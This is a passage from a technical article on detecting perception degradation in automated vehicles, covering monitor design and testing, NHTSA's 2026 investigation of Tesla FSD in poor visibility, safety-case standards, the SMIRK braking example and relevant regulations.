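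Comparing sensors can also reveal degradation. Suppose the camera normally confirms 98% of the vehicles that the radar tracks, but has confirmed only 70% over the last ten seconds. Either the camera has become worse or the radar is reporting objects that don't exist, and either is a reason to slow down. This check finds nothing on an empty road, where there are no vehicles to compare, so in fog the first car that reveals the problem may also be the one the vehicle has to avoid. The check also fails when heavy rain weakens both sensors at once.

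The third signal is unusual features. From ordinary driving, the developer calculates the mean μ of the encoder's features and their covariance Σ, which describes how they vary together. For each new image with features z, the monitor computes

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

D² is large when the features are far from the mean or occur in a combination that is rare in ordinary driving. A strange new billboard can produce a large D² without making perception worse, so the monitor may react to distractors too. Failing to detect real degradation is more dangerous. If training makes the encoder produce the same features for a clear road and a hazy one, a monitor that reads only those features can't detect the haze. It needs the raw image or an earlier layer of the network as input.

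An autoencoder avoids this dependence by working directly on the image. It's a network that compresses and then reconstructs images, and because it has learned from ordinary images, it reconstructs unusual ones badly. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built one into SMIRK, a simulated emergency braking system for pedestrians. The autoencoder compresses images by about 97% and rejects any whose mean squared reconstruction error exceeds 0.004. The researchers set this threshold so that the number of rejected validation images roughly matched the number of true outliers, which doesn't mean that the rejected images were the right ones. They also had to switch the autoencoder off for objects closer than 10 metres, where its results were highly unreliable.

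### Testing the monitor before release

A monitor can miss degradation, raise false alarms, or warn too late. The developer has to measure all three, and the first two depend on each other. Suppose perception is degraded in 1% of driving, and the monitor detects 95% of the degraded minutes but also raises an alarm in 2% of the normal ones. The table shows what happens in 10,000 minutes, with a less sensitive threshold for comparison:

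| Setting | True alarms | Missed minutes | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% detection, 2% false alarms | 95 | 5 | 198 | 32% |
| 80% detection, 0.2% false alarms | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80% |

At the first setting, only about a third of the alarms are true, and the driver gets a false one roughly every 50 minutes. Many drivers would learn to ignore the alarms. Alarms at the second setting are more credible, but the monitor misses four times as much degradation. For a commuter whose car has degraded perception during 5% of driving, 71% of the alarms from the same monitor at the first setting would be true.

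Whether false alarms or missed alarms matter more depends on how the vehicle responds to an alarm. The developer can tolerate many false alarms if each one only slows the vehicle from 70 to 60 km/h, but an alarm that stops the vehicle in a motorway lane must almost never be false.

To count how often the monitor misses degradation, the tester first has to define degradation by detection range rather than weather, because a thin mist that leaves every pedestrian detectable at 40 metres needs no alarm. The tester should place targets at known distances and label a recording as degraded when the encoder can no longer detect targets at the required distance. The tester should count episodes of degradation rather than frames or minutes, because a monitor that detects 95% of foggy minutes might still miss the first minute of every fog bank. If the monitor catches all of 59 independent episodes,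 the tester can claim with 95% confidence that it catches more than 95% of such episodes.

A monitor's average detection rate can still overstate its benefit. In the fog example, suppose the encoder fails once per million kilometres of all driving and the monitor always triggers a safe response when it detects fog. If the monitor catches 95% of foggy kilometres and its misses are unrelated to the encoder's failures, one failure per 20 million kilometres goes uncaught. If it catches only half of the kilometres in which the encoder fails, the rate is one per 2 million. The tester therefore needs a separate detection rate for the scenes in which perception failed.

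The braking calculation also determines how early a warning must come. In the earlier motorway example, glare reduced the detection range to 45 metres on a wet road. With a half-second delay, a car can stop within that distance only if it is travelling at 61 km/h or less. A car travelling at 72 km/h that slows gently, at 2 m/s², needs about two seconds to reach that speed, including the delay. An alarm that comes when the glare begins is therefore about two seconds late. A human driver who has looked away needs longer. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep their lane without constant supervision, generally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car starts to stop itself. At 72 km/h, the car travels 200 metres in ten seconds, which is beyond the range of any camera in dense fog.

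### NHTSA's investigation of Tesla

NHTSA is investigating whether the degradation detection in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) works. FSD is a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes using only cameras while the driver supervises. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes the four crashes that prompted the investigation. They happened in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, and one killed a pedestrian.

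On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The agency must take this step before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), estimates that the inquiry affects 3,203,754 vehicles and lists nine crashes, one fatal and another with an injury. The agency planned to analyse six more recent incidents that may be related.

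NHTSA has not found that the vehicles have a safety defect, and it still refers to an "alleged defect". It reports that, in the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes with missing or late warnings, and in each of these FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. This combination is the most worrying for a developer because the monitor and the detector failed together, though the agency has not established a common cause. Based on these incidents, NHTSA is concerned that the monitor is inadequate both in its original form and after an update, but it has not concluded that this is so.

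Tesla began to develop that update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to NHTSA. Tesla's own analysis concluded that the update, had it been installed, "may have affected" three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them. It suggests no benefit in the other six. When NHTSA opened its engineering analysis, it didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

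The count of nine crashes is not enough to calculate a miss rate, which also requires the number of drives with poor visibility and the number in which the monitor responded correctly. The count itself may be too low, because Tesla described limitations in its data and labelling that prevented a uniform search for relevant crashes.

In a letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asked for much of this missing evidence. Its questions would serve any developer as a test plan for a monitor:

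- How much time passes between an obstruction coming into view, the system recognising it, the alert and the disengagement?
- How many true and false positives and negatives did the monitor produce, and at what threshold?
- Which visibility conditions can the system not recognise at all?
- When Tesla reduced false braking related to poor visibility, did the number of missed detections rise?

NHTSA also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and requested all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". It also asked about public statements, including Elon Musk's post that FSD "can operate in all conditions". Such statements matter because an operating limit offers little protection if the person supervising the car believes the car has no limits.

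According to NHTSA, Tesla announced a method in April 2025 that it calls direct photon counting, which it said eliminates the degradation that glare causes. NHTSA has asked for the tests behind this claim. A method that uses more of the sensor's data could recover detail that ordinary image processing discards, but not detail that the sensor never recorded because its pixels were saturated.

Tesla's reply to the letter was due on 12 August 2026. As of early October, there was no public sign of a recall or of NHTSA closing the case.

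### From test results to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer divides the overall claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Many safety cases use Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that shows which evidence supports which claim.

Each test result in this argument depends on assumptions. For instance, the 299 approaches in the rain example count only if they were independent, represented the ODD and used the software that the developer releases. Each condition is a further claim that needs its own evidence.

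For the claim "perception is unaffected by listed distractors within the ODD", the argument could look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The list contains the distractors that matter | Sensor analysis, searches of recorded drives, share of failures with a new cause | Some triggers have no name, and nobody can prove the list complete |
| Each listed distractor leaves the object list within tolerance | Altered images, real recordings of the same streets with and without the distractor | Altered images may differ from real ones, and distractors may combine |
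| The encoder still responds to relevant changes | Pairs such as a pedestrian and a life-size poster, each in dry and wet conditions | The developer chose the pairs |
| Remaining failures are rare enough | Failure-free approaches, weighted by exposure | Trials may be correlated, and exposure may differ between cities |
| The vehicle recognises when it leaves the tested conditions | Missed detections, false alarms and warning times of the monitor | The monitor may fail in the same scenes as the encoder |
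| The evidence applies to the released version | Version records, replay of old recordings, repeated tests | Replay doesn't show how new errors would develop in traffic |

"Unaffected" has to mean "within the stated tolerance", because no real encoder is completely unaffected. The claim also covers only the listed distractors, so a reader who accepts every row except the first still has no assurance about a distractor that the developer overlooked.

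Doubts about the six sub-claims add up, so if each held with 95% confidence, the developer could be sure of only 70% confidence that all of them hold. No statistical test gives a confidence for the first row, so a single percentage for the whole argument would be more precise than the evidence supports.

### What ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 and AMLAS require

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that use AI. As Abbaspour and colleagues describe it, the developer derives safety requirements for the AI system, links each one to data requirements, verifies the system alone and in the vehicle, and monitors it in use. A modified AI system needs new approval before it returns to operation. Hodge and colleagues note that the document sets these objectives but doesn't prescribe how to verify them.

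The developer must therefore choose the numbers, and can easily choose inconsistent ones. In their own example, Abbaspour and colleagues require a function that detects the edge of the ODD to be at least 99% accurate and to make no more than one false classification in ten hours. The function gives at least five answers per second, or 180,000 in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% would allow 1,800 errors in that time, while the second limit allows only one. A developer who tested only the accuracy could pass a function that wrongly reports the edge of the ODD three times a minute.

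UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, applies to the whole autonomous product. It requires a safety case, lists hazards and topics that the case has to address, and calls for an assessment by people independent of the case's authors. The developer also has to define measurements to check after release whether the case's claims still hold. For distractors, one measurement could be how many times per 1,000 kilometres the car brakes with nothing in its path. The standard sets no pass mark for perception.

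AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, focuses on the learned component. It has six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and integration into the vehicle. Each stage ends with its own argument, and together the stages produce 34 documents, datasets and other pieces of evidence. AMLAS is the most specific of the three about which evidence to collect, but the developer still chooses the tests and their limits.

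### SMIRK as a worked example

Borg and colleagues published a complete AMLAS safety case for SMIRK's pedestrian recognition, together with the software and data. SMIRK brakes for pedestrians on simulated country roads. The argument is long even though its ODD is limited to speeds up to 70 km/h, at most one pedestrian, no other traffic, and a clear day with the sun overhead.

The team first identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian and braking for something that isn't one ("ghost braking"). The radar reports an object when a collision is less than four seconds away, which is 78 metres at 70 km/h. An object detector then looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, the autoencoder and a set of simple rules check the result before the car brakes.

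The written requirements include these limits:

| Property | Limit |
|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% |
| False detections within 80 m | At most one per 1,000 images |
| Sequences of five images with no more than one miss | At least 99% |
| Position error within 80 m | At most 50 cm |

The limit for sequences is stricter than the 7% limit if misses are independent from image to image. A detector that missed 7% of pedestrians would then fail in about 4% of the sequences, and it would have to miss no more than about 3.3% to succeed in 99% of them. If misses came in runs, the relationship would be different, so it makes sense to require both limits.

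The researchers simulated 4,928 scenarios with eight human figures and 100 with geometric shapes. They used different figures for training, internal tests and final verification, so that the detector could not pass by recognising a figure it had already seen. Engineers from a company that had not worked on the model led the verification. They evaluated groups such as children and distant pedestrians separately.

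The final stage tests the whole system in closed loop. Three starting positions, three distances, six figures, three walking speeds, five directions and three car speeds give 2,430 combinations. The team reduced these to 25 scenarios, which are too few to cover every pair of values, although the paper claims that they do. Six figures and five directions alone form 30 pairs, and each scenario covers only one of them. In the published list, the child never walks straight towards the car. The verification images include that case, so the team tested the detector on it but not the complete braking system. The businessman in four of the 25 scenarios also appears in the development data, so those four are weaker evidence of how the system handles people who are not in that data.

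SMIRK's evidence about distractors is limited. The objects that must not trigger braking are spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders on a simulated road through green fields. Borg and colleagues themselves conclude that using a simulator particularly limits the value of such negative examples. Real roads also have posters, reflections and shadows that look much more like people than a cube does.

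The autoencoder can also cause the hazard that SMIRK exists to prevent. SMIRK permanently ignores any object the autoencoder rejects, so wrongly rejecting a real pedestrian once cancels the braking. The autoencoder also runs only after the detector has reported a pedestrian, so if fog hides the person from the detector, it never examines the image. It can reduce ghost braking, but it isn't a degradation monitor, and the safety case depends on the simulator never producing fog. The researchers stress that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

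### What the law requires

UN Regulation No. 157 sets requirements for perception. For speeds up to 60 km/h, the manufacturer has to declare a forward detection range of at least 46 metres. A car travelling at 60 km/h on a wet road needs about 44 metres to stop, assuming the friction of 0.4 and half-second delay used earlier, which leaves a margin of about two metres. The system also has to detect conditions that shorten the range and compensate for them, for example by slowing down or returning control to the driver. An approval authority examines the manufacturer's safety documentation before the car goes on sale.

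The EU has a separate regulation for fully automated vehicles, 2022/1426. The manufacturer has to show that the vehicle recognises the limits of its ODD and responds when it reaches them, and authorities audit the manufacturer's safety concept and safety management. The regulation includes an indicative criterion of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Demonstrating this through driving data alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, so in practice the manufacturer has to rely on other evidence.

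In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Tesla certified its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, and began commercial service with a small number of them in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the agency opened an inquiry the same day into the process and technical data behind the certification. The inquiry concerns compliance with federal vehicle standards, some of which Tesla may have judged inapplicable to the Cybercab, and doesn't assess whether the car's perception ignores shadows.

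FMVSS 127, the US standard for automatic emergency braking that NHTSA adopted in 2024, includes a small test of distractors. The car must not brake hard by itself when it drives over a steel plate or passes between two parked cars. A system can pass both tests and still brake for a shadow or a billboard. None of these UN, EU and US rules sets a general limit on how far a distractor may change a perception system's output.

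### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA, has argued that people whose task is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may explain away contrary evidence. Her critics and supporters often discuss the British Nimrod, a military aircraft that caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. A review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that a type with decades of service must be safe.

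Parts of SMIRK's safety case show how the same tendency could arise. The researchers took a target of 93% accuracy from an example in AMLAS and checked by experiment that SMIRK could meet it, rather than deriving it from an acceptable number of collisions. A target chosen this way reflects what the system can achieve, which may differ from what safety requires.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the bias comes from people, not from the format, and that a developer without a safety case can be just as biased but leaves no written argument for others to challenge. They also propose that the people writing the safety case list reasons why each claim might be false and then try to rule them out. In the distractor example, this means starting with the third column of the table. A developer can reduce the bias further by fixing the pass rule before the test and giving an independent team the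 authority to block the release.

SMIRK supports part of this reply. Everything in it is public, so an outsider can count the scenarios and find that 25 are too few. But its formal reviewers all came from organisations that took part in the project, and the error remained in the published paper.

Independent review is less effective when relevant evidence was never collected. If a company's records don't reliably identify crashes in poor visibility, as NHTSA suspects of Tesla's, an assessor can check every step of the argument and still accept an underestimate of the failure rate. The assessor also needs access to the raw logs and has to test whether a known failure would have appeared in them.
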